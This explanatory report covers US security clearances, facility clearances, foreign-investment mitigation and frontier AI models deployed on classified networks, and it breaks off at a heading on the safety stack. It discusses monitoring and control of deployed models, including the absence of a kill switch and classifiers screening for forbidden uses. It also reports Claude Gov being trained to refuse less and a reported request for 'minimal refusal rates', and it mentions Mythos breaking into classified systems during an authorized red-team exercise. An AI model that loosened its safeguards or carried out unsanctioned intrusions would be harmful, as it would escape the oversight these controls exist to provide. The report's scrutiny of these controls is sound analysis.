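# Security clearances and classified work inside frontier AI companies

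## How do security clearances and classified work function in a private company?

A security clearance is a government's decision that a named person may receive classified information up to a stated level. In the United States, many clearance holders work for private companies. ClearanceJobs, a trade site for cleared workers, reported roughly 984,000 industry enrolments in the government's automated background monitoring in September 2026. Shipbuilders, aircraft makers and software firms have employed cleared workers for decades. Since 2024, the frontier companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI among them), have become more involved in classified work. Between them, they have hired cleared staff, put models on classified government networks and appointed former intelligence and defence officials to their boards and advisory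 councils.

Security clearances and classified work affect who may work on the most capable AI systems, how researchers at frontier AI companies can cooperate, and what those companies can tell the public. The rules are public, but how a particular company has applied them mostly isn't, so much of what follows describes what the rules would require of a frontier company, and only sometimes what one has done.

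Most of the rules for companies are in the *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), Part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations. It binds every company that receives classified information from the executive branch. Five federal bodies share oversight, and the relevant one for most companies is the Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War. Its Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) investigates people, clears companies and inspects them.

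### Levels, compartments and need to know

*EO 13526* (2010), a presidential order in the Code of Federal Regulations, sets three levels of classification based on the harm that officials could reasonably expect from a leak. A leak of Confidential information would cause damage to national security, Secret information serious damage, and Top Secret information exceptionally grave damage. The order covers information that the government owns, produces or controls. Whether officials could classify research that a company does for itself is a separate legal question.

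A clearance sets the highest level of classified information a person may see, but the person also needs a reason to see each particular item. The Code of Federal Regulations defines an authorized person as someone with a favourable government decision, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know, meaning that the person's task requires the information. An engineer with a Top Secret clearance who maintains a model for one agency has no right to read what another agency's analysts type into it.

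Some classified information requires further approval beyond a clearance. Sensitive compartmented information (SCI) concerns intelligence sources and methods, and special access programs protect particular military or intelligence projects. Officials divide this material into compartments so that each person sees only part of it, and the agency that owns a compartment decides separately whom to admit. A person in a job advertised as "Top Secret/SCI" therefore needs two approvals, often from two different offices.

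### Clearing a person

Nobody can apply for a clearance on their own. An employer or agency has to sponsor them. A company may sponsor only its own employees and consultants, and only after determining that access is essential to a classified contract. It must also keep its requests to the minimum, and the rule forbids building up a "cache of cleared employees", so a frontier company can't clear its whole research staff in case the government needs them later.

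The applicant then proves citizenship by showing the company a birth certificate, passport or naturalization certificate. Non-citizens, including permanent residents, do not qualify for a clearance, according to DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities*. The only exception is a limited access authorization, which DCSA can grant up to the Secret level when a non-citizen has rare skills that a specific contract urgently needs and no cleared or clearable citizen is readily available. It covers a single project and lapses when the project ends. It does not cover intelligence information, communications security material (the keys and equipment that protect government messages) or anything that officials have not approved for release to the person's own country.

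A citizen then fills in the Standard Form 86, a long questionnaire about past addresses, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and criminal record, and submits fingerprints with it. The company's security officer checks that the form is complete but may not use the answers for any other purpose or share them with anyone else in the company, including the applicant's manager. Investigators run automated record checks and interview people where necessary, and some agencies add a polygraph. Confidential and Secret access require the same tier of investigation, while Top Secret and SCI access require a deeper one.

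Adjudicators, the officials who assess an applicant's file, use thirteen guidelines published by the Director of National Intelligence in Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD 4). The guidelines cover allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, criminal conduct, handling of protected information, outside activities and use of information technology. Adjudicators consider the whole person rather than treating any single guideline as a pass-fail test. They take into account how long ago something happened and whether it is likely to recur, and resolve remaining doubt in favour of national security. Foreign influence probably causes the most difficulty for AI researchers, since a naturalized citizen with parents abroad has to explain those ties.

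Outright refusals are rare. At a March meeting between officials and contractors, the director of the Pentagon's hearings office said that 98% of all applications and reinvestigations end in favourable decisions. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises the classification system, recorded the figure in its *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026). The figure overstates a random applicant's odds of approval, because companies have little reason to sponsor people they expect to fail, and non-citizens are not counted.

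After a favourable decision, the employee signs a nondisclosure agreement, normally Standard Form 312, in front of a witness. The agreement is between the employee and the United States government, so the employer cannot release anyone from it, and it still applies after the job and the clearance end. The employee also assigns to the government any money earned from an unauthorized disclosure. An employee who refuses to sign gets no access, and the company must report the refusal. People given access to SCI sign a further agreement that includes prepublication review, a duty to submit relevant writing to the government before publishing it.

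Until recently, the government reinvestigated clearance holders every few years. It now uses continuous vetting, in which computers constantly check criminal, financial and other records and send alerts to security staff. The *Personnel Vetting QPR* (2026) records that periodic reinvestigations ended at the end of June 2026. The new system has its own backlog. ExecutiveGov reported that a contractor's security executive complained at the committee's meeting on 2 September 2026 that unresolved alerts had kept some employees from moving to new positions or programs.

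The wait for a clearance is the practical obstacle. ClearanceJobs reported that, according to figures DCSA gave at the September meeting, an initial Top Secret clearance for a contractor's employee took 243 days on average: 20 to start the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to adjudicate. A Secret clearance took 197 days, split 21, 59 and 117. Adjudication now takes longer than investigation at both levels. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) gives much shorter times, 60 days for the deeper investigation and 40 for the lighter one, but it leaves out adjudication and counts only the fastest 90% of cases. ClearanceJobs has also pointed out that the council's averages mix contractors with a very large number of military recruits. The DCSA figures are therefore the relevant ones for a company planning a hire.

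Many people start sooner. DCSA can grant temporary eligibility, normally for up to a year, if nothing adverse has turned up, but only to citizens. A person who already holds a suitable clearance can carry it to a new employer without another investigation. The council reported that such transfers took about two days within the Pentagon, which largely explains why companies compete for people who are already cleared.

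### Clearing a company

An employee cannot use a security clearance at a company until the company has a clearance too. A facility clearance is the government's decision that a company may have access to classified information. *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, sets the conditions. A company cannot apply for a clearance itself, so a government customer or a cleared contractor must sponsor it for work that requires classified access. The company must also exist under US law, be located in the United States or its territories, and have a record of lawful conduct.

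In a company with a facility clearance, the holders of three posts must have personnel clearances at the same level as the facility's. The senior management official, usually the chief executive or the head of the site, remains accountable for the classified operation. The facility security officer runs security day to day. The insider threat official runs the programme for spotting employees who might leak, steal or sabotage. One person may hold more than one of these posts.

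The company lists its other directors, senior officers and majority owners, and DCSA decides whether each must be cleared. If someone doesn't need a clearance, the board passes a formal resolution that the person will have no access to classified information and holds no position from which to harm the company's classified work. A company could, in principle, exclude a famous founder from classified work this way. It can also place classified work in a subsidiary. DCSA processes the subsidiary separately, then decides whether the parent needs a clearance as well.

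The government publishes no register of cleared companies, and the rule forbids a company to use its facility clearance for advertising or promotion. Companies may advertise jobs that require a personnel clearance, so job postings are often the most visible sign of cleared work. The level of any facility clearance at OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, and the conditions attached to it, are not public. Anthropic has described itself as the first frontier company to deploy models on the government's classified networks. This implies that cleared people run the models somewhere, but not which company's clearance covers which part of the work, since a cloud provider or another contractor may operate the system.

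### Foreign ownership, control or influence

A company that meets every other condition for a clearance can still fail to qualify because of its investors. Foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) exists when a foreign interest has the power to direct or decide company matters in a way that could expose classified information or harm a classified contract, even if it has never used that power. A foreign government could hold such power through shares, contracts or a say in who joins the board.

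The company discloses its foreign ties on Standard Form 328, and DCSA weighs them together, considering the foreign country's record of spying on the United States, its security agreements with the US government, the size of the stake, whether a government backs the investor and how sensitive the work is. Loans and income count as well as shares, so a foreign state that is a lender or a very large customer may matter even if it owns no shares. According to ISOO's minutes, an industry representative complained that the question about agreements with foreign persons was so broad that answering it took months of internal coordination. She also wanted more than the 30 days companies now have to report significant changes. A frontier company with customers around the world and frequent funding rounds would presumably have both problems.

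Foreign investment does not bar a company from classified work. If the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) finds that a company is under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI), it requires measures to mitigate it. DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements* describes the main instruments used when the FOCI comes from ownership.

| Instrument | When it fits | What changes |
|---|---|---|
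| Board resolution | The foreign holder cannot appoint a director. DCSA's example is a British national with 10% of the votes. | The board certifies every year that the holder has no access. |
| Security control agreement | The holder can appoint a director but does not control the company. The example is a Danish corporation with 25%. | At least one cleared US citizen joins as an outside director. Access stays unrestricted. |
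| Special security agreement | The foreign holder effectively owns or controls the company. | The holder keeps a minority voice on the board. Top Secret, SCI and some other categories may need a finding that access is consistent with the national interest. |
| Proxy agreement or voting trust | The foreign holder effectively owns or controls the company and gives up its votes. | Three cleared US citizens vote the shares. Access stays unrestricted. |

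Gulf state funds show how this might apply to AI. The Qatar Investment Authority put more money into Anthropic in a $65 billion funding round, according to Zawya's *Qatar's QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed investment company, was a major winner when Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, according to Fitzgerald's *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* (2026). The rocket company SpaceX has owned xAI since February 2026. Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Draws Billions in Orders From Middle East Funds* (2026) cited unnamed people who said the Saudi and Kuwaiti state funds had each ordered between $1 billion and $5 billion of SpaceX shares.

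These sums are huge, but the ownership stakes they buy may well be small. Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026) reports that SpaceX raised $75 billion in its offering. Even a fully filled $5 billion order would be under 7% of the shares on sale, and a much smaller part of the company. According to the trade publication Corporate Compliance Insights, mitigation can become necessary from a 5% holding, with tougher terms if the investor has rights such as a veto over board decisions.

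An investor's control over the company matters more than the size of its investment. According to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, its amended share registration, Elon Musk can decide the election of a majority of the board. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026) report in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* that founders also control Anthropic, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) identifies it as a Delaware corporation, which satisfies the requirement of US law. On these facts, a passive Gulf shareholder with no board seat seems to call for only a board resolution, the lightest instrument, though this is an inference from the rules. A side agreement, a large loan or a right to block decisions could change the answer, and so could the fact that the investor is a government. Any requirements DCSA has imposed on either company are not public.

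SpaceX's history suggests how much foreign investment a military contractor can have. ProPublica reported that a major investor testified that the company, already one of the most important US military contractors, had Chinese shareholders on its books. No rule prohibits Chinese ownership in a military contractor, though the government regulates it heavily and treats it as a serious security concern.

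### Rooms, networks and cloud impact levels

A company with permission to see classified information needs separate approval to store it, according to *Safeguarding classified information* in the Code of Federal Regulations. Secret documents can be kept in an approved safe or a secured area. Since January 2026, contractors have been able to approve their own open storage areas if they follow DCSA's procedures.

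Work with SCI requires a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), a room or building accredited under Intelligence Community Directive 705. The company submits a construction security plan before it builds. An accrediting official must then approve the walls, doors, locks, alarms and soundproofing, and in some cases the shielding against faint signals from electronic equipment. People must leave their phones outside. Contractors told the March meeting that accreditation was taking 12 to 18 months. They also feared that a new government tool for judging the risk of stray signals would rate every site as high risk and force expensive refits.

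Computers used for classified work need a separate authorization. The company appoints a cleared manager for its classified systems, documents their security controls and submits the documentation to the government, where an authorizing official decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. DCSA supervised about 4,550 such contractor systems in March 2026, and an authorization took 64 days on average against a limit of 90. To connect a system to a government classified network, such as SIPRNet, the Pentagon's main Secret-level network, the company first needs approvals from other Pentagon offices.

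Large AI models usually need far more computing hardware than fits in a contractor's secure room, so cloud data centres matter here. The Pentagon sorts cloud services by impact level, a number for the sensitivity of the data that they may hold:

- Level 2 covers public and other uncontrolled information.
- Level 4 covers controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but below the classification system.
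- Level 5 covers more sensitive unclassified information, including that of national security systems.
- Level 6 covers classified information up to Secret.

The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the scheme, dropped Levels 1 and 3 in an earlier revision, according to FedScoop's *DISA releases new cloud security requirement guide*. The scheme has no level for Top Secret, and DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025) leaves work above Secret to other policies.

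DISA gives a cloud service a provisional authorization at a given level, and the military customer then authorizes its own system running on that service. For level 6, assessors start from the strictest civilian federal standard and add military controls, according to Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)*. *DoD Cloud Computing Impact Level 6*, a guide from the consultancy Coalfire, explains that the hardware must be dedicated to classified work. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, holds authorizations at levels 4 and 5 for its GovCloud regions and at level 6 for a separate Secret Region. A level 5 authorization, like the one described in Google Cloud's *U.S. Department of Defense (DoD) Provisional Authorization*, permits no classified information, which is easy to miss in a press release because the number sounds close to the top of the scale.

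### From job offer to first login

Suppose a frontier company with a contract and a Secret facility clearance wants an engineer to support its model on a Secret network. Once she accepts a written offer in writing, the company may request her investigation the same day, before she starts, provided that her employment will begin within 45 days of the clearance.

The employee is a US citizen who has never held a clearance. At September's average speeds, the opening paperwork would end around 22 March, the investigation would end around 20 May, and the decision would come in mid-September. She then signs the nondisclosure agreement and attends a security briefing, the company confirms her need to know, the network's owner creates an account, and she logs in. Until then she can do unclassified work. Temporary eligibility could let her log in months earlier, but it would not give her access to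 communications security material. If she had come from another contractor with a current Secret clearance, she might have waited only days.

A permanent resident with the same skills is stopped at the citizenship check, before the questionnaire. The company could request a limited access authorization, but a senior official at the contracting agency would have to agree that no suitable citizen was readily available. Even with the authorization, the engineer might not get an ordinary account on a shared Secret network, because the network is likely to carry intelligence or allied governments' information, which the authorization excludes. The company would more likely keep the engineer on the unclassified version of the model. Export law would not prevent this, because it does not count permanent residents as foreign persons. It might prevent a colleague on a temporary work visa from doing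 the same work, because it treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States as an export.

A large foreign investor can delay or end a company's classified work. If the company is still seeking its facility clearance and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) finds foreign ownership, control or influence, no classified work can begin until mitigation is in place. DCSA can process an engineer's clearance in parallel, but she gets no access until the company has its own. If the company was cleared before the investor arrived, it can keep its clearance while it negotiates mitigation in good faith, as long as no classified information appears at risk. If the talks fail, DCSA invalidates the clearance. The company then can't win new classified contracts, and the engineer can keep working on an existing one only if the customer agrees. By the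 end of fiscal year 2027, DCSA aims to vet 90% of companies within 14 days of a complete application and to have mitigation in place within 45 days on average. However, contractors' complaints about the disclosure form suggest that much of the delay comes before the application is complete.

If the company also has to build its own accredited space, which contractors reported takes 12 to 18 months, the engineer will have her clearance long before she has a place to do classified work. Working at the customer's site avoids most of that wait. Using a cloud region that DISA has already authorized for Secret data can too, as long as she has an approved place to connect from.

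## Which AI models run on classified networks, and how do they differ from the public ones?

Frontier models first reached classified networks on the infrastructure of cloud providers and defence contractors, which already held the authorizations that the AI companies lacked. Microsoft said in May 2024 that it had put OpenAI's GPT-4 on an isolated cloud for US intelligence agencies. Government customers could also use two of Anthropic's ordinary models, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, through AWS, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus*. Anthropic also worked with the Department of Energy in 2024 to evaluate a model in a Top Secret environment, according to its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, filed against the Pentagon and other agencies in March 2026.

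In November 2024 Anthropic formed a partnership with Palantir, a data-analysis company with long experience of military work. Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) reported that Claude would run in one of Palantir's most strictly vetted systems, hosted by AWS at impact level 6, which covers information up to Secret. According to the companies' announcement, carried by TechPowerUp, Palantir and AWS held the level 6 accreditation. Anthropic supplied the model and did not need its own accreditation for the system around it.

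In June 2025, Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers only. It said that agencies "at the highest level of U.S. national security" were already using them. An unnamed person told Nextgov/FCW that the models could work in Top Secret environments.

A month later the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, as Albon reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (2025). The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to intelligence, and to brief officials on what their models could do and where the technology was heading, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). The Pentagon could give them test datasets and briefings on missions and threats. The contracts did not immediately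 put Google's, OpenAI's or xAI's models on the Pentagon's classified networks. As late as March 2026, Anthropic wrote in its complaint that Claude was reportedly the only frontier model there.

### The nuclear weapons laboratories

The laboratories that design and maintain US nuclear weapons belong to the Department of Energy and made their own arrangements. Los Alamos runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer for national security research, according to *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), claimed in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that his company was the first to deploy models at the National Laboratories.

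The laboratories have decades of scientific data and can generate more by simulating things like nuclear reactions and the decay of materials. AI companies are short of such high-quality data. The partnerships also create more places where model weights could be stolen. CSIS points out that the laboratories' classified weapons systems sit on closed networks, but much of the supporting research happens on less restricted ones. A foreign intruder trying only to steal an AI company's model weights from a laboratory might appear to be spying on nuclear systems, and the United States might retaliate more harshly than it would for commercial theft.

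### Who holds agreements now

The War Department's official announcement of May 2026, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, lists eight companies that have agreed to put AI on the Pentagon's classified networks: SpaceX (which owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, AWS, Oracle and Reflection, a start-up backed by Nvidia. Anthropic is not on the list because the Pentagon had designated it a supply-chain risk after a dispute over limits on military use. Meta is not on the list either.

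The agreements cover impact levels 6 and 7. DISA's published scheme stops at level 6, and Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) describes level 7 as a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems. An agreement doesn't mean that a model is running. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some companies were already on contract while others were still settling the details. The department gave no start dates or prices.

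By September at least two of the new suppliers had models in use. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that about 90% of classified work had moved off Anthropic's models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He added that users of Maven, a military intelligence and targeting system built by Palantir, preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok, xAI's model, faster than both. Michael had pushed for the switch, so his comments are weak evidence about the models' quality, but they do show that ChatGPT and Grok were in use on Maven.

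| Company | Model | Network level | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude, through Palantir | 6 | November 2024; Pentagon use due to end by October 2026 |
| Anthropic | Claude Gov | Top Secret, according to an unnamed source | In use by June 2025; Pentagon use due to end by October 2026 |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT, version not public | 6 and 7 | First agreement February 2026; on the May 2026 list |
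| SpaceX (xAI) | Grok, version not public | 6 and 7 | May 2026 |
| Google | Not named | 6 and 7 | May 2026 |
| Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, AWS, Oracle | Not named | 6 and 7 | May 2026 |

### GenAI.mil is not a classified network

Most military users access these models through GenAI.mil, a Pentagon website for unclassified work. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. ChatGPT and Grok joined on 31 August 2026, according to Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026). All three are cleared for impact level 5. The Pentagon had also planned to add Claude, but the dispute ended the talks.

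The site passed a million users in its first two months, out of about three million people who could use it, as Smith reported in *OpenAI Reaches Classified AI Deployment Deal With DOW* (2026). The War Department reported 1.3 million users after five months.

The government versions can do less than the public ones. An unnamed official told Vincent that Claude at home does in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems. On GenAI.mil, the official could not build agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision), connect the models to other software or use the models inside an email inbox. This is hard to reconcile with the War Department's count of hundreds of thousands of agents on the site, unless the official and the department mean different things by "agent". This is one person's account of an unclassified system, but classified networks have tighter restrictions,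 so the gap there may well be wider.

### How a model runs on an isolated network

A computer needs a copy of a model's weights and enough specialized chips to run it, and on a network with no internet connection, both have to be inside the network. In the Palantir arrangement, an analyst types a question into Palantir's software, which passes it to the copy of Claude in the same environment and displays the answer. The exchange never reaches Anthropic's servers. At Los Alamos, the model runs on the government's supercomputer. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon allows only cloud deployment, not deployment on edge devices (hardware in the field, such as a drone), according to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026).

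Models on classified networks get updates more slowly than public ones. A company can replace a model on its own servers in an afternoon, but an isolated network can't download anything. Staff usually bring files in on scanned disks or through a one-way link, after someone responsible for the network has approved the transfer. A large change may also need a new security review. How Anthropic and OpenAI handle this step isn't public. Anthropic told a federal appeals court that the Pentagon can test models before deploying them, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). Classified users therefore probably run older versions than the public does, and would also wait longer for fixes to newly found jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training.

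AI companies learn very little about how their models are used on classified networks. On a public service, the company can keep records of conversations, scan them for misuse and close accounts. On a classified network, the prompts may be classified, so the records stay on the network, and only cleared people with a need to know can read them. The company presumably receives only what the customer chooses to pass on in unclassified form, such as complaints and feature requests, plus anything its own cleared staff are free to repeat.

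Anthropic told the appeals court that once the Pentagon has deployed a model, the company has no visibility into it, no technical means of controlling it and no "kill switch". Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying this, because the Pentagon was accusing it of meddling in military operations, but the claim is consistent with what Amodei told Bloomberg. When Bloomberg asked him whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know, according to The Intercept.

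Even without a kill switch, the company has influence, because it decides how to train a model before handing it over and can decline to supply the next version. But it can't watch or stop the copy the customer already has.

OpenAI describes a closer connection. It says it runs its own safety stack (the filters, monitors and refusal training around a model) on the Pentagon's classified cloud and can update the classifiers, the programs that screen for forbidden uses. The two companies' accounts don't necessarily conflict, since they concern different contracts and hosting. But OpenAI's arrangement would require the classifiers to run inside the classified network, and only cleared people could look at what they flag.

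### What Anthropic changed in Claude Gov

One kind of government version differs from the public product in where it runs and who administers it. An example is ChatGPT Gov, which OpenAI released in early 2025. Agencies can run it in Microsoft's commercial or government cloud, with administrative controls to help them meet federal security rules (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Its first military customers were the Space Force and the Air Force Research Laboratory, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic drops Claude Gov for natsec customers*.

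With Claude Gov, Anthropic changed the model itself. Its complaint refers to a "custom fine-tuned version of Claude" for classified networks. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on selected examples, which alters its weights and so its behaviour. In the announcement, Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025), the company listed four improvements:

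- The models refuse less often when a user gives them classified information.
- They have a better understanding of intelligence and defence documents.
- They are more proficient in languages and dialects that matter to national security.
- They interpret complex cybersecurity data better for intelligence analysis.

The first change is needed because a model that refuses to summarize documents marked Secret is useless to an analyst who reads them all day. Refusing makes sense for a public model, since such a document may be a leak.

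Anthropic said in its court complaint that the models more readily accept requests it forbids civilian customers to make, including requests involving military operations and threat analysis as well as classified documents. The company also added a government addendum to its usage policy that lets customers analyse lawfully collected foreign intelligence, which the civilian policy forbids. Both versions of the policy ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare without human oversight.

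OpenAI has used this against its competitors, writing that other AI companies had "reduced or removed" their safety guardrails for national security work and relied mainly on usage policies. It did not name the companies, and it had just won a contract that Anthropic had lost. Anthropic's own account supports "reduced", at least for refusals, but not "removed". OpenAI says that it does not give the Pentagon models without guardrails. However, The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that a contract document released by the government includes a request for OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates", a phrase that OpenAI says it rejected.

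### Did Claude Gov have the same safety testing?

Anthropic said in the announcement that Claude Gov "underwent the same rigorous safety testing as all of our Claude models". Outsiders have almost no way to check whether this is true. The company did not list the tests, publish scores or say which public model it had started from. Only people who work in classified environments can use Claude Gov, so outsiders can't question it and compare the results with what Anthropic reports, as anyone with an account can do with a public Claude model.

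Even if the claim is accurate, it is narrower than it sounds, because two models can take the same tests and get different results. Anthropic trained Claude Gov to refuse less, so one would expect different scores on any test that measures refusals. The important questions are how much the scores differ and whether the training also loosened refusals that nobody meant to change, such as those for requests about biological weapons.

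The same tests may also be the wrong ones for classified work, because safety tests for a public chatbot mainly cover harm that members of the public might do with it. An intelligence agency could run into other problems, like a model that misreads an intercepted message and states its conclusion with too much confidence. Anthropic wrote in its complaint that it has never tested Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance, and it gave that as a reason for forbidding both.

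Government testers can check the claim better than anyone else outside the company. If the Pentagon used its chance to test Claude Gov before deployment, it has the evidence, but no results are public. The Department of Energy's 2024 evaluation came before Claude Gov was announced, so it isn't evidence about Claude Gov.

Anthropic could settle part of the question without revealing secrets by publishing the list of tests and Claude Gov's scores alongside those of the public model it came from, at least for questions that contain nothing classified. Until then, the statement remains the company's own claim about its product.

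### The NSA's use of Claude Mythos

The National Security Agency (NSA) is a Pentagon agency that intercepts foreign communications and helps protect government networks. In April 2026, while the rest of the Pentagon was getting rid of older Anthropic models, two unnamed sources said the NSA was using a new one, Claude Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Anthropic had limited the model to about 40 organizations, 12 of which it had named, because it considered the model's ability to attack computer systems too dangerous for general release. One of the sources said other parts of the Pentagon were using it too. Reuters said it could not immediately verify the story in *National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (2026).

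The Financial Times later reported, citing people familiar with the arrangement, that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive cyber operations and that about six Anthropic engineers were inside the agency to help customize it. *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, a Tom's Hardware article about the report, notes that the sources did not know whether the engineers took part in live operations.

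A presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, eventually gave the exception a basis in policy. It orders agencies to end contracts with any company that tries to restrict how the government uses its AI, but allows limited waivers for pressing needs. The NSA's use of Mythos is such a case, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*. The NSA could not readily switch to OpenAI, because OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon excludes the department's intelligence agencies unless they sign a new one.

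In June 2026 the administration put export controls on Anthropic's newest models, and the company pulled back their release. Some NSA analysts learned they would lose access to Mythos 5, though the agency may have kept earlier versions under older arrangements, according to two unnamed people cited in Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). Earlier that month, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a civilian agency, had gained access to Mythos Preview but had no clear White House instructions on how to use it, according to DiMolfetta's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026).

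Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. A US official later told The Economist's defence editor that Warner had misunderstood, and that the agency's red teams, which attack its own networks to find weaknesses, had used Mythos in an authorized exercise. This suggests that the model is very good at finding flaws. It does not establish that Mythos runs on a classified network, since a red team could use it on an ordinary one and carry the findings across.

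In late June, the government let selected organizations use Mythos again, as Moon reported in *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (2026). By 1 July it was preparing to lift all the controls, according to Kelley and DiMolfetta's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). Neither step shows that the NSA's red teams regained access, and Michael did not say in September whether the NSA's work was part of the 10% of classified work that still ran on Anthropic's models.

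## What do cleared employees do, and can they check how a model is used?

An AI company's cleared employees may be the only staff who can see how a customer uses its model for classified work, because some of them work inside the classified network or beside the users. In February 2026, OpenAI publicly cited these employees as one reason the Pentagon would not misuse its models. Whether they can help prevent misuse depends on what the customer lets them see, what they have the power to stop and whom they may tell.

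The best evidence is a set of contract papers that The Intercept obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, cover the agreements that the Pentagon signed with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025, plus later amendments. Only OpenAI's papers include an agreement for classified networks. The government had not yet released the other companies' equivalent agreements when The Intercept published in September 2026.

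### The jobs

The most visible job is that of the forward-deployed engineer, who works alongside the customer, typically connecting a model to the customer's data and working out why it fails at a task. Under an amendment dated 27 February 2026, OpenAI places engineers within the military to help government employees install and use its system. These engineers can work in "warfighting support settings", including the combatant commands, which are the headquarters that run military operations in a region or a field such as cyber warfare. Roughly six Anthropic engineers are reportedly inside the NSA, and they seem to have a similar role.

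A second group looks after the safety stack. OpenAI says that cleared safety and alignment researchers, who study whether a model behaves as its developers intend, will be "in the loop" and will help improve the system over time. These researchers are probably the ones who will maintain the classifiers on the classified network and review what they flag.

Evaluators test models on government material, such as test datasets the Pentagon may supply under the 2025 agreements. If a dataset is classified, only cleared staff can examine the model's mistakes. One version of OpenAI's contract requires the company to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models." Evaluators learn how well a model does on sample tasks, but they don't see what analysts later ask it to do.

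The companies also agreed to advise officials. Engineers and policy experts from all four take part in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imagined crisis. Google agreed to brief officials on how adversaries use AI, in both classified and unclassified settings. All four companies agreed to forecast the risks of upcoming models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that this was a conflict of interest and that independent assessors would serve the public better. Her objection also applies to detecting misuse, because the employees best placed to notice it work for the supplier, and much of their job is to keep the customer satisfied.

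Neither of The Intercept's two articles on the papers describes any special term about clearances, foreign nationals or what employees may publish. This is weak evidence that no such terms exist, because the government redacted later additions to the work, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. Even without such terms, the ordinary clearance rules would keep most non-citizens out of classified work and bind cleared staff to secrecy.

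The February amendment has a section titled "System Oversight", but the government blacked out all of it. The section might set out who monitors the model and who receives the records, or it might concern only the government's supervision of OpenAI. The papers released for Google and xAI contain no such section, but those companies' agreements for classified networks are still missing, so the absence doesn't show that they have less oversight.

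### What did OpenAI promise?

OpenAI published its account of the agreement on 28 February, the day after reaching it. The company ruled out three uses of its technology: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons systems, and high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" system. It said that cloud-only deployment, a safety stack it controls, cleared staff and contract terms would protect these limits. It also claimed that the agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified AI, including Anthropic's.

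The Intercept (2026) objected in March that outsiders couldn't verify any of this because OpenAI had released only snippets of the contract. The papers released in September didn't solve this, because the government redacted the relevant parts. Outsiders can still consider what each safeguard could do if it worked as OpenAI describes.

### Cloud-only deployment

OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board, so a model provided only through the cloud could not power one. The argument is a good one for a drone that has lost contact with its base, and the cloud-only limit doesn't depend on anyone noticing a violation.

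Cloud-only deployment is a much weaker safeguard in other cases. A model in a data centre could choose a target and send it to a weapon over a data link, or draw up a target list for officers to approve. Cloud-only deployment also does nothing to prevent surveillance, because analysts use data centres to search large collections of personal data.

Running a model in a cloud does not by itself let a company see how it is used. Claude ran in a cloud, and Anthropic says it could not see any of the Pentagon's use of it.

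### The safety stack

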